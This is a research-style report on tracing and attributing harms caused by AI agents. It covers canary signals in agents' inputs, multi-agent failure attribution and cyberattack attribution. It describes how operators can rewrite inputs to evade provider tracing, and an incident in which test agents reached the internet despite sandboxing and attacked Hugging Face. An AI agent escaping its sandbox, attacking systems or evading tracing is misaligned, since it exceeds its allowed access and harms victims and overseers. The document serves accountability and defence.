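An exact string takes little compute to search for and is very unlikely to appear by accident. Six random letters and digits, as in the reference number above, allow about 2.2 billion combinations. Search time grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the window, not the size of the provider's whole archive. In the paper's tests on conversations, the provider recovered nearly all exact strings, with almost no false matches, when the agent's software passed messages on unchanged, but only about 20% when the software reworded them.

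The alternative is to use meaning or style as the signal. The signals might be a particular topic and tone of voice in a phone call, or the subject and layout of a web page. A small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimates which of these properties each session has. Any one property will appear in many unrelated sessions, so the evidence comes from the combination.

Suppose each of five properties appears in 5% of unrelated sessions. If the provider looks for only one of them, the false match rate is 5%. If it requires at least three of the five, and the properties occur independently, the rate falls to about 0.12%. In practice the properties won't be entirely independent, because some, such as a formal tone and a legal topic, tend to occur together. The true rate will therefore usually be higher, and researchers have to measure it.

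Chocron and colleagues check how often each candidate property occurs in 500 ordinary texts and keep those that are moderately common. A very rare property would make the message look suspicious, while a very common one would hardly narrow the search.

### How often the search finds the right session

The paper tests these combinations in three settings. In the conversation test, a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, generated the text, and the test set had 180,000 conversations with signals and 180,000 without. The web test used real pages from a public archive, which a model had rewritten to add properties such as looking like a charity's or university's site. In the cyber test, an agent searched for a hidden string by attacking purpose-built websites whose pages contained the signals.

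The table gives the results with five signals. The last two columns show the false match rate multiplied by the number of sessions the provider searches.

| Setting | Marked sessions recovered | False match rate | Wrong candidates among 1,000 sessions | Wrong candidates among 50,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 15 | 750 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 106 | 5,300 |
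| Cyber agents | 96.4% | 3.6% | 36 | 1,800 |

The recovery rates are almost identical in all three settings, but the false match rate for web pages is seven times the rate for conversations. Comparing recovery rates alone would miss this difference.

The cyber results are also much less certain than the conversation results. The test included only 28 marked sessions with five signals, so one more miss would have reduced recovery to 92.9%. It measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions. Even if none of them had matched, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 2%, which would mean 1,000 wrong candidates in a window of 50,000 sessions.

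Providers can reduce false matches by making the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more agents. In the cyber experiment, where at least five of seven signals had to be found, one classifier setting recovered every marked session and wrongly matched 3.8% of the others. The strictest setting reduced false matches to 0.1% but recovered only 71.9% of marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues report that they chose their preferred setting after seeing these results, so it might do somewhat worse on new data.

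### When the operator rewrites what the agent reads

An operator who expects a search may use software to rewrite incoming text before it reaches the model. How much this reduces recovery depends on how many signals the overseer placed and how many the provider has to find. In the cyber test with seven signals and a threshold of five, rewriting reduced recovery from 100% to 96.9% when the operator knew nothing about the pool of signals, and to 84.4% when the operator knew the whole pool but not which signals were in use. With three signals and a threshold of two, rewriting by the better-informed operator reduced recovery to 64.7%.

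Conversations were more vulnerable. Against the better-informed operator, recovery with nine signals was 92% at a threshold of two and 47% at a threshold of four. With three signals, recovery at a threshold of two was 20%. A low threshold therefore helps catch operators who rewrite their inputs, but it also produces more false matches.

The main argument for the method is that an operator who removes the signals by rewriting should also make the agent worse at its task, if the signals are part of what the agent needs to read. The evidence is strong for exact strings. When software tried to remove them in the cyber test, the agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9%.

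The evidence is weaker for combinations of meaning. With five signals, the agent succeeded in 21.4% of sessions without any rewriting, in 17.9% when the operator knew nothing about the pool, and in 25.0% when the operator knew all of it. Each result with rewriting differs from the result without it by one session out of 28. Placing the signals may itself have lowered the agent's success rate, which was 46% on the unmodified sites. An overseer shouldn't assume that evading this kind of signal would make an operator's agent much less successful.

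### Why a low false match rate can still produce a long list

A stricter rule for conversations uses nine signals and requires the provider to find at least six. It recovers 79.0% of marked sessions and wrongly matches 0.20% of the rest. An unmarked session therefore has a 99.8% chance of not being matched, which is different from the probability that a matched session is marked.

Suppose that 50,000 sessions were active in the search window and that one of them belongs to the agent. The expected numbers of candidates are:

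- Right: 1 × 0.79 = 0.79
- Wrong: 49,999 × 0.002 ≈ 100

The list would therefore contain about 100 wrong candidates and at most one right one. A candidate picked at random from such lists would be the agent's session less than 1% of the time. With only 1,000 sessions in the window, there would be about two wrong candidates, and a random pick would be right about 28% of the time. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When true matches are rare, even a small error rate produces more false matches than true ones.

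The size of the window matters as much as the quality of the classifier. If a provider handled calls from 500 different sessions every second, a window of 1,000 sessions would cover two seconds and a window of 50,000 would cover 100 seconds. The timing of an alert from an opened file might be accurate enough for the shorter window, but the time an overseer sent an email probably wouldn't be, because the agent might not read it for several minutes.

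If the overseer doesn't know which provider to ask, the list of candidates grows again. Four providers that each searched 1,000 sessions would together return about eight wrong candidates and still at most one correct one.

The best remedy is to repeat the test with new signals. If false matches were independent, each of the 100 innocent accounts would have a 0.2% chance of matching again, so on average only 0.2 of them would remain. The agent's account would have a 62% chance (0.79 × 0.79) of matching both times. But false matches may not be independent. An account that runs thousands of customer-service conversations could match repeatedly just because so many of its sessions resemble the overseer's messages.

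Real traffic may also produce more false matches than the tests did. The 0.20% figure comes from a large but synthetic sample of conversations. When online shops are busy, a provider's window might be full of conversations about refunds, and signals designed for a refund scam would match a larger share of those than of a varied test set.

### Where the method can't reach, and whom it can harm

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run on the operator's own hardware, since no provider has logs of them to search. Their method covers open models that a hosting company runs for its customers, because that company has accounts and can keep logs. A zero-retention contract may also leave the provider with nothing to search.

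The overseer must also be able to reach the agent while it is running. If an agent publishes one false report and shuts down, nobody can place a signal in its inputs afterwards. The method works much better against a scam that continues for weeks or an agent that keeps probing a network. If the operator splits a campaign across several accounts, the overseer has to trace each one and then show that the same operator controls them all.

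Tracing depends on the provider's cooperation. The paper assumes that the provider searches honestly and doesn't warn the operator, which is reasonable if the provider has a reputation to protect and the customer is unremarkable. It is less reasonable if the provider is running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face intrusion, because the provider would be searching for evidence against itself. A provider abroad might ignore the request.

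A correct match can still point to someone who did nothing wrong. Other agents may read a signal on a public web page, so the provider might find the exact string in the log of an agent doing harmless research. The account may also belong to a person whose agent followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The search has then found the right agent, and suspending it would stop the harm, but someone other than the account holder wrote the instructions.

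The search also exposes other account holders. To check 100 wrong candidates, the provider's staff would have to look through 100 customers' sessions, which might include medical questions or business plans. An abusive government could also use the procedure to unmask a critic who publishes through an agent. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authenticated bodies with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, and log them for audit. They also intend the results as leads for human review, not as grounds for automatic enforcement. Before acting on a candidate, an overseer could compare the model's outputs in that session with the agent's known actions. A session that contains both the planted signals and the text of the scam messages is far stronger evidence than the signals alone.

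## Computing which agent in a group caused a failure

Attribution is easiest when one operator runs every agent involved, has recorded everything they did and can run them again. A company testing its own agents is often in this position. It already knows who owns the agents, so it only has to work out which agent's action caused the failure, and to what degree.

Even finding which agent in a group caused a failure can be difficult. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent mistook the eleventh film in the table for the tenth. This was the mistake to correct, although the group did not give its wrong answer, five instead of six, until step 19.

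Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call such a mistake the decisive error. Let τ be the recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ(i, t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues' definition resembles the but-for test, except that it also corrects the steps after t. Suppose agents make unrelated mistakes at steps 5 and 20, and either would ruin the answer. Neither mistake passes the but-for test. Under their definition, step 5 is decisive, because correcting it means correcting step 20 too. If no single correction is enough, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, instead choose the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most, which need not be the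 earliest.

### Model judges and their scores

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling which agent and step caused each failure, and each was initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

A language model then judged the same runs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log more likely to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often (53.5% of the time), and reading step by step identified the mistaken step most often (14.2%). Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time.

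The best methods of 2026 first work out which later steps used each result, so the judge can trace a mistake from where it began to where it showed. Deng and colleagues draw a graph of these dependencies. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives the judge details of the steps linked to the final result and an outline of the rest.

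| Method | Model | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (best of three for each column) | GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 300 from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
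| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Liao and colleagues used the same model as the 2025 study, so better organisation of the evidence accounts for much of the improvement. (Their figures here combine separate results for the benchmark's two parts.) They also withheld the correct answer to each task from the judge, whereas Luo and colleagues supplied it for Who&When. An overseer investigating a real failure may not have the correct answer.

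Attribution is still difficult in long runs. The 1,140 runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and Luo and colleagues' method gets within five steps of the one that caused the failure in only 36.2% of them. Fuller records help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that tests on the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed gains of up to 76.5% when the judge had full records, including what each agent read, rather than outputs alone.

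The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a judge that simply read the whole log, using the same model on both benchmarks, found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro sample and 17.9% of Who&When runs.

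A judge can also score well because of where the labels fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. No single action had made success impossible, so by convention the label went near the end of the run. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. They therefore want researchers to report how much a method outperforms the best such rule. Several published methods still clearly outperform such rules on other data.

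Weak judges can still help engineers decide what to repair. Zhang and colleagues' three methods made many errors on individual runs, but all three correctly identified the agent most often at fault across a set of runs.

### Rerunning with one step changed

A judge that reads a log can only estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Liao and colleagues' method, for instance, has the model imagine the corrected run. An investigator who can rerun the system can test it:

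1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Change that step and nothing else.
3. Let the agents continue, several times if their behaviour varies.
4. Do the same without the change, and compare how often each version fails.

Suppose the film-counting group fails in nine of ten reruns with the original step 16, but in only one of ten with a corrected version. Those results are much better evidence that step 16 caused the failure than a judge's opinion of the log.

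Restoring an earlier state can require more than an exact copy of its data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of an AI model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that position too, all 24 runs matched.

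The faulty copies agreed with one another every time, so only comparing them with the original run revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed replay methods and found no reported measurements of this agreement for any of them.

Replay can also show that a failure had no single decisive moment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes rerunning 60 failed coding tasks from successive points to estimate the remaining chance of success at each point. The decisive step came a median of 27% of the way through. In some runs the chance of success dropped sharply at one step, but in others it fell gradually, and calling one step "decisive" is not very informative in those cases. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 352 continuations for one run of 81 steps.

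Like the but-for test, changing one step at a time misses both causes when two mistakes were each enough to produce the failure.

### Shapley values for three agents

Suppose three agents handle a company's payments. Agent A enters the wrong bank account, and agents B and C check the payment. One approval is enough to release it, and both approve. Correcting A's mistake would have saved the money, but a refusal by B alone or C alone would not have.

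The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants, gives all three agents a share of the failure. To compute the shares, we start with all the agents behaving correctly, then introduce their actual mistakes one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, we assign the failure to the agent whose mistake triggers it.

| Order of mistakes | Mistake that brings about the failure |
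|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. For n agents, the general formula for agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that excludes i, and v(S) is 1 if the failure occurs when only the agents in S make their mistakes.

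| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one step at a time | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values add up to one, so they could be used to divide a loss among the agents. But calculating them exactly requires the outcome for every combination of agents, which means 8 outcomes for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. The values also depend on what counts as correct behaviour for each agent, and they don't show whether any agent broke a rule.

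### How Audita assigns responsibility

Audita, the system that Du and Chen proposed in August 2026, combines signed records, a theory of actual causation and replay. Applied to the payment example, it would work like this:

1. Each agent signs its messages. Every message cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have, such as "payment 418 released". The messages go into a log protected by a Merkle tree.
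2. The operator defines the bad outcome precisely, for example "money reached an account that is not on the supplier's file". Audita follows the citations back from that outcome.
3. Audita discards any command whose stated effect never happened or never contributed to the outcome. If C approved the payment after B had already released it, C's approval drops out here.
4. It grades the remaining actions using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. An action's degree is 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is a minimal set of actions to change and W is the set of facts held fixed. If an action belongs to several such sets, the highest degree counts. If both approvals counted, changing A alone would prevent the loss, and so would changing B and C together, so A gets 1 and the others 1/2 each.
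5. It reruns the events with the supposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

The citations can form a single chain or a network. Nian and colleagues also argue that when an outcome comes from joint behaviour, auditors need to recover a network of interactions.

Audita then compares the signed record of each agent's conduct with a list of that agent's duties. Its verdict covers duty, breach, causation and harm, as in negligence law, so it can record that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome.

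Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of agents that answered school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They added some faults deliberately. They measured responsibility error, the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values, 0.408 for changing one step at a time, and 0.589 for a model judge.

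The scoring explains part of this gap. The "true" degrees come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the error if fulfilled. A judge that names only one agent can't do well on these cases. Shapley values beat Audita on the smallest of the three models tested, by 0.041 to 0.111.

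The second test used CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents that Du and Chen based on 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on the benchmark's main accident types. Du and Chen set the correct answers using the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so this result mainly shows that the software applies the definition correctly.

Audita blamed nobody in 300 accidents that had no culprit. Model judges blamed somebody in every run, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer. A judge naming an agent is therefore weak evidence that any agent was at fault. Who&When could not have revealed this problem, because every run in it has a culprit.

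Audita's verdicts depend heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed only this duty standard and kept the causal facts the same, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts changed. An overseer therefore needs to see the standard along with the verdict.

The method also loses its advantage if nobody can rerun the events. On Who&When's fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while model judges scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. The time for the exact calculation roughly doubles with each additional candidate action. Eight candidates took 0.92 seconds and fourteen took 62 seconds, so thirty would take about 47 days at that rate.

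### Whether the assumptions hold in open settings

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: an investigator can replay the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. These assumptions are reasonable for a closed warehouse system, but much less so elsewhere.

| Assumption | Open market | Network shared by several organisations | Society |
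|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Firms run their agents separately, and one changed order can alter every later price | A defender can restore its own machines but not an attacker's agent | Nobody can return people to what they believed before |
| No influence outside the record | Agents react to prices without citing the messages behind them | Agents can change files or settings that others later read | People talk to one another and follow many sources |
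| Keys never stolen | Plausible for closely supervised firms, less so for every account | Intruders often try to steal credentials | Most people don't sign what they say |

Exact replay is difficult even on the operator's own hardware. Du and Chen had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. Hosted models may answer differently each time, so Audita has to compare failure rates across many reruns instead. With 100 reruns of each version and a 5% limit on false reports, its formula requires the observed failure rate to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the set margin. With 1,000 reruns, it requires about 9 points more than the margin. Small contributions to an outcome would therefore take many reruns to confirm, even if every participant were software.

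To measure the effect of unrecorded influence, Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the log. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it didn't assign too much to any agent in any of the 1,200 trials. We can't infer from this figure how much it would miss in a market, where most of the influence between agents may pass through prices.

Signatures protect against a forged record. When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned copy of the log, the analysis attributed the failure to an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. With signatures, the forged messages didn't change the verdict. But Audita would attribute messages signed with a stolen key to the key's owner.

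An attacker with its own valid key can still use the trick described earlier to make an innocent agent a true cause of the harm. In 600 trials of such attacks, Audita never labeled the innocent agent culpable.

Even if all three assumptions held, Audita would apply only to outcomes that become true at a particular time, such as a payment reaching the wrong account. Du and Chen exclude harms that build up without crossing a threshold, which would rule out a slow loss of public trust.

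### Why a record can clear the innocent but not convict all the guilty

Suppose a shop's forecasting agent has a duty to use the last 30 days of sales and to show its calculation. It does both, but its forecast is wrong and the shop runs out of stock. Anyone can verify from the signed record that the agent followed its duties, without knowing how many customers would come. The record can't show that the forecast was wrong, because that depends on facts outside it.

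Du and Chen prove a general version of this point for any standard of fault that depends only on an agent's signed conduct and the inputs it acted on. Such a standard is *sound* if it clears every agent that followed its duties, and *complete* if it finds at fault every agent whose wrong output caused the harm. If an agent can follow its duties and still make an honest mistake that causes harm, no standard can be both, because it would have to clear that agent and also find it at fault.

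An auditor could close the gap by checking whether each output was correct, but would then have to solve the agents' task as well. In the shop example, the auditor would have to produce a better forecast than the agent did.

"Innocence" here means only that an agent broke none of its listed duties. If the shop had also required the agent to check for public holidays, the same forecast might have counted as a breach. An operator could therefore make its agents look blameless by giving them few duties.

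## Attributing cyberattacks that agents carry out

A company investigating its own agents starts with their logs and already knows who runs them. The victim of a cyberattack usually has neither advantage. It has to trace the attack from a few compromised machines to the person or organisation responsible, often without knowing whether an agent took part.

### From a machine to an organisation

Investigators were attributing cyberattacks long before AI agents existed. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into three levels. On the technical level, analysts work out how the attack worked. On the operational level, they determine its overall design and build a profile of the attacker. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, because analysts can get fewer of the answers directly from the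 machines. For example, a log may show which computer an intruder connected from, but not who was paying the intruder.

Technical clues can link one attack to another. Attackers often reuse servers, and if they rented a server, the hosting company may have registration records. Stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys) can show where an intruder has been. Shared code can also link attacks if it isn't widely available. Researchers concluded that the same people had written Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a program for remote access, because the two shared important modules that few others could have obtained.

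An attacker's habits can suggest a location. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors alleged that the officers switched off their control system at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched business hours in Shanghai. The choice of target can suggest a motive. Stolen card numbers point to criminals, product designs to a competitor, and military plans to an intelligence agency.

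Investigators often link machines to an organisation by identifying one person. In an example from Rid and Buchanan, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike found somebody using the name "cpyy" in several related intrusions. Registration data connected the name to a man whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the pictures, including military hats, led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing but report that some security firms are sceptical of research into online personas.

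Governments can also draw on sources that a private victim doesn't have. Investigators of Moonlight Maze, a campaign of intrusions into US government networks in the late 1990s, even checked overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

A careful finding gives a separate level of confidence for each step. Suppose a security firm is 98% sure that certain servers were used in an attack. If they were, the firm is 85% sure that a particular group was running them. If that is also true, it is 70% sure that a government gave the order. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 58%. Intelligence agencies more often use phrases such as "high confidence", which describe the quality of the evidence and don't correspond to a fixed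 percentage.

### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) organises such clues by describing each event in an intrusion with four features: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capability (the tools and techniques it used) and the victim. These are the corners of a diamond, and investigators use the corners they know to fill in the ones they don't, which at the start usually include the adversary. For example, a victim might find malware on its network, extract the address of the server that controls it, and look for other victims whose machines contacted the same server.

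The model separates the adversary's operator, who carries out the attack, from its customer, who stands to benefit. These terms fit AI agents awkwardly, because the agent carries out the attack and so would be the "operator" in the model's sense. The person or organisation that deployed the agent, called the operator until now, might be the customer, or might never have wanted an attack.

Security companies still use versions of the model. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes an adapted version and warns that without a structured approach, analysts too easily rely on assumptions, selective evidence or the name another company has already given an attacker. A structured approach helps analysts find gaps in the evidence, but it can't by itself show that someone has planted a clue.

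### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer attacked the organisers' computers and disrupted the Wi-Fi and the official website. Security firms found apparent links to several countries in its code. Some parts resembled tools associated with Chinese groups. One file contained a hidden record of the software used to build it, and this record exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

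Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the file. The record described older programming tools than those used to build the program. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus malware to frame the group. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks.

An exact match couldn't distinguish Lazarus from an imitator, since both would produce it, even though it looked like the best evidence available. A clue's value depended on how difficult it would be to fake. Motive was little help, because North Korea had a long-standing conflict with the host country and Russia had a grievance over its team's doping ban.

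Rid and Buchanan pointed out that working hours and language are easy to fake. An AI agent could make this even easier, since it can write convincing comments in many languages and work on any schedule. Even without deception, an agent's habits may reveal little about its operator. It needs no breaks, so its active hours may not match the operator's working day, and its coding style may reflect the model, which thousands of unrelated customers also use.

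The size of an attack is also becoming a less reliable clue to the size of the organisation behind it. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry, describes one operator who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. An attack on that scale would previously have required a team.

### What shows that an agent was at work

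Evidence that an agent carried out a cyberattack has to distinguish the agent from a person at a keyboard and from a script, an ordinary program that follows fixed instructions. A sign is useful if agents produce it much more often than people or scripts do.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks an attack is equally likely to have come from an agent or from a person using scripts. If 90% of agent attacks and 60% of scripted attacks are very fast, speed raises the probability of an agent from 50% to only 60%. If half of agent attacks and 1% of scripted attacks leave behind prompts (the instructions given to a model), finding prompts raises it from 50% to 98%. These rates are invented, since nobody has a large, reliable set of cases from which to measure them. The table gives a rough ranking of the types of evidence.

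| Sign | What else could produce it | Strength as evidence of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| High speed | A script | Weak |
| High volume, day and night | A script, or a team working in shifts | Weak |
| Many parallel attempts that differ from one another | A large team, or several unrelated intruders | Moderate |
| Quick, sensible reactions to unexpected problems, thousands of times over | A large and very well-organised team | Fairly strong |
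| Recovered prompts or agent logs | Planted files, or a person who only asked a model for advice | Strong if they match the attacker's actions |
| A provider's records of the model calls | A person who carried out the model's suggestions by hand | Very strong if the records include tool calls and results |

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a high volume of actions is weak evidence that an agent carried out an attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reports that the company recovered 17,613 actions. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July 2026 and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They averaged one every 22 seconds for almost 108 hours. An ordinary scanning program can send that many requests in less than a minute. If each action took a person two minutes, a team of about sixteen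 working in eight-hour shifts could also have kept up.

Speed and flexibility together are more revealing. Scripts are fast but can handle only the situations their authors foresaw, and people can't improvise thousands of times a day. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in the attacker's speed and autonomy rather than in its individual moves. An investigator who looked only at the techniques could therefore have thought people carried it out.

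Variety is another useful sign that agents carried out an attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents encoded their material in hundreds of different formats. Hundreds of agents that each solved the same problem from scratch would likely produce many formats, whereas a programmer would normally choose one and keep using it.

Recovered prompts and agent logs are better evidence because they can connect a model's output to a particular action. If a log records an unusual command two seconds before the victim received it, coincidence is unlikely. But an attacker could forge files on a server they control, so investigators should check those files against the victim's records.

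### When the provider finds the attack first

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had discovered after noticing suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September. As the provider, it could see the accounts, their instructions and what Claude did in response, so it did not have to infer from the pace of the attack that an agent was involved. The attackers had about thirty targets and succeeded against a small number of them.

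Anthropic also estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the attack, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. A victim could hardly have made this estimate, because it sees the same commands whether a person or an agent chose them. But Anthropic's logs would not include any planning or hacking that the attackers did without Claude, which would make Claude's true share lower.

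The logs were much less informative about who was behind the accounts, because the attackers had falsely told Claude in their prompts that they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Its public report included little of the evidence for this, and some security researchers complained that it lacked the technical indicators, such as server addresses, that would have let them check the finding.

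A provider that discovers an attack therefore tends to know the agent and the account first, and has to look outside its own records for the organisation and some of the effects. A victim, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, knows the effects first and has to look outside its own records for everything else.

### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and could describe how the intruder had moved through its systems and which credentials it had taken. The intruder seemed to be running on a framework for AI agents that do security research.

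Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used or who had deployed them. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open one without restrictions, but both suggestions were wrong. It was also too late to plant a canary for a provider to search for, because the attack was over. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported soon afterwards that the company had not publicly attributed the attack.

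The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. Some reached the internet anyway, and agents using two models attacked Hugging Face. Those using an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and those using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, carried out the rest.

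OpenAI did not know this when Hugging Face published its disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Its staff traced this to an ExploitGym test but at first had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

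The Diamond Model makes it easy to see how much changed in those four days.

| Feature | What Hugging Face had reported by 16 July | What the two companies knew after 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Part of its own production systems | The same, with signs that the agents had also used other people's accounts |
| Capability | An agent framework with an unknown model | Agents from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests |
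| Infrastructure | Short-lived sandboxes and public web services | The same, plus an OpenAI server and a shared storage account |
| Adversary | Unknown | Agents run by OpenAI, which had not intended the attack |

### What the three matches proved

While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files in an account on the platform of another company, which it calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to the July attack.

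This first match proved that OpenAI's agents had obtained the same credentials as Hugging Face's intruder, but not that they were the intruder. Two attackers can steal the same credential, or find it where someone has left it exposed online. The files in the storage account were publicly accessible, so an outsider could have taken the credentials from there. OpenAI therefore says the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

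Hugging Face then reported that it had found the hostname of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A hostname is a computer's name on a network, and this one belonged to an internal server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's agents. The hostname was the most direct link to a particular organisation, but somebody could have planted it, as somebody planted the North Korean clue in Olympic Destroyer. More realistically, an outsider could have broken into OpenAI and been attacking Hugging Face from there.

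The third match was the storage account, which Hugging Face had also found. The match connected the two investigations through infrastructure, the kind of link that Rid and Buchanan describe. It did not identify who was using the account, and an investigator who asked the platform for the account holder's name would have found the wrong person. The account belonged to an unrelated customer of Organization 1 whose credential had become public, so anyone who found the credential could have put files there.

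Each match had a plausible innocent explanation, but all three together are much harder to explain that way. An outsider would have had to know of or use OpenAI's internal server, use the same storage account as OpenAI's agents, and obtain the same Hugging Face credentials, all at about the same time. The matches weren't fully independent, since the credentials were in the storage account, but they still justified treating the two investigations as one.

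OpenAI's records contained the agents' tool calls and reasoning during the attack, which made an outside intruder a very unlikely explanation. Only these records could show which agents had taken part.

### The part that chance played

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were behind the breach when Hugging Face answered its request for help with what looked like a separate clean-up task.

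The alert that led to this request was also fortunate. According to OpenAI, the agents' actions against its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July. If the agents had left those systems alone afterwards, there would have been no alert on 19 July. The companies might still have made the connection, because Hugging Face had evidence containing the hostname, but somebody would have had to recognise whose server it was.

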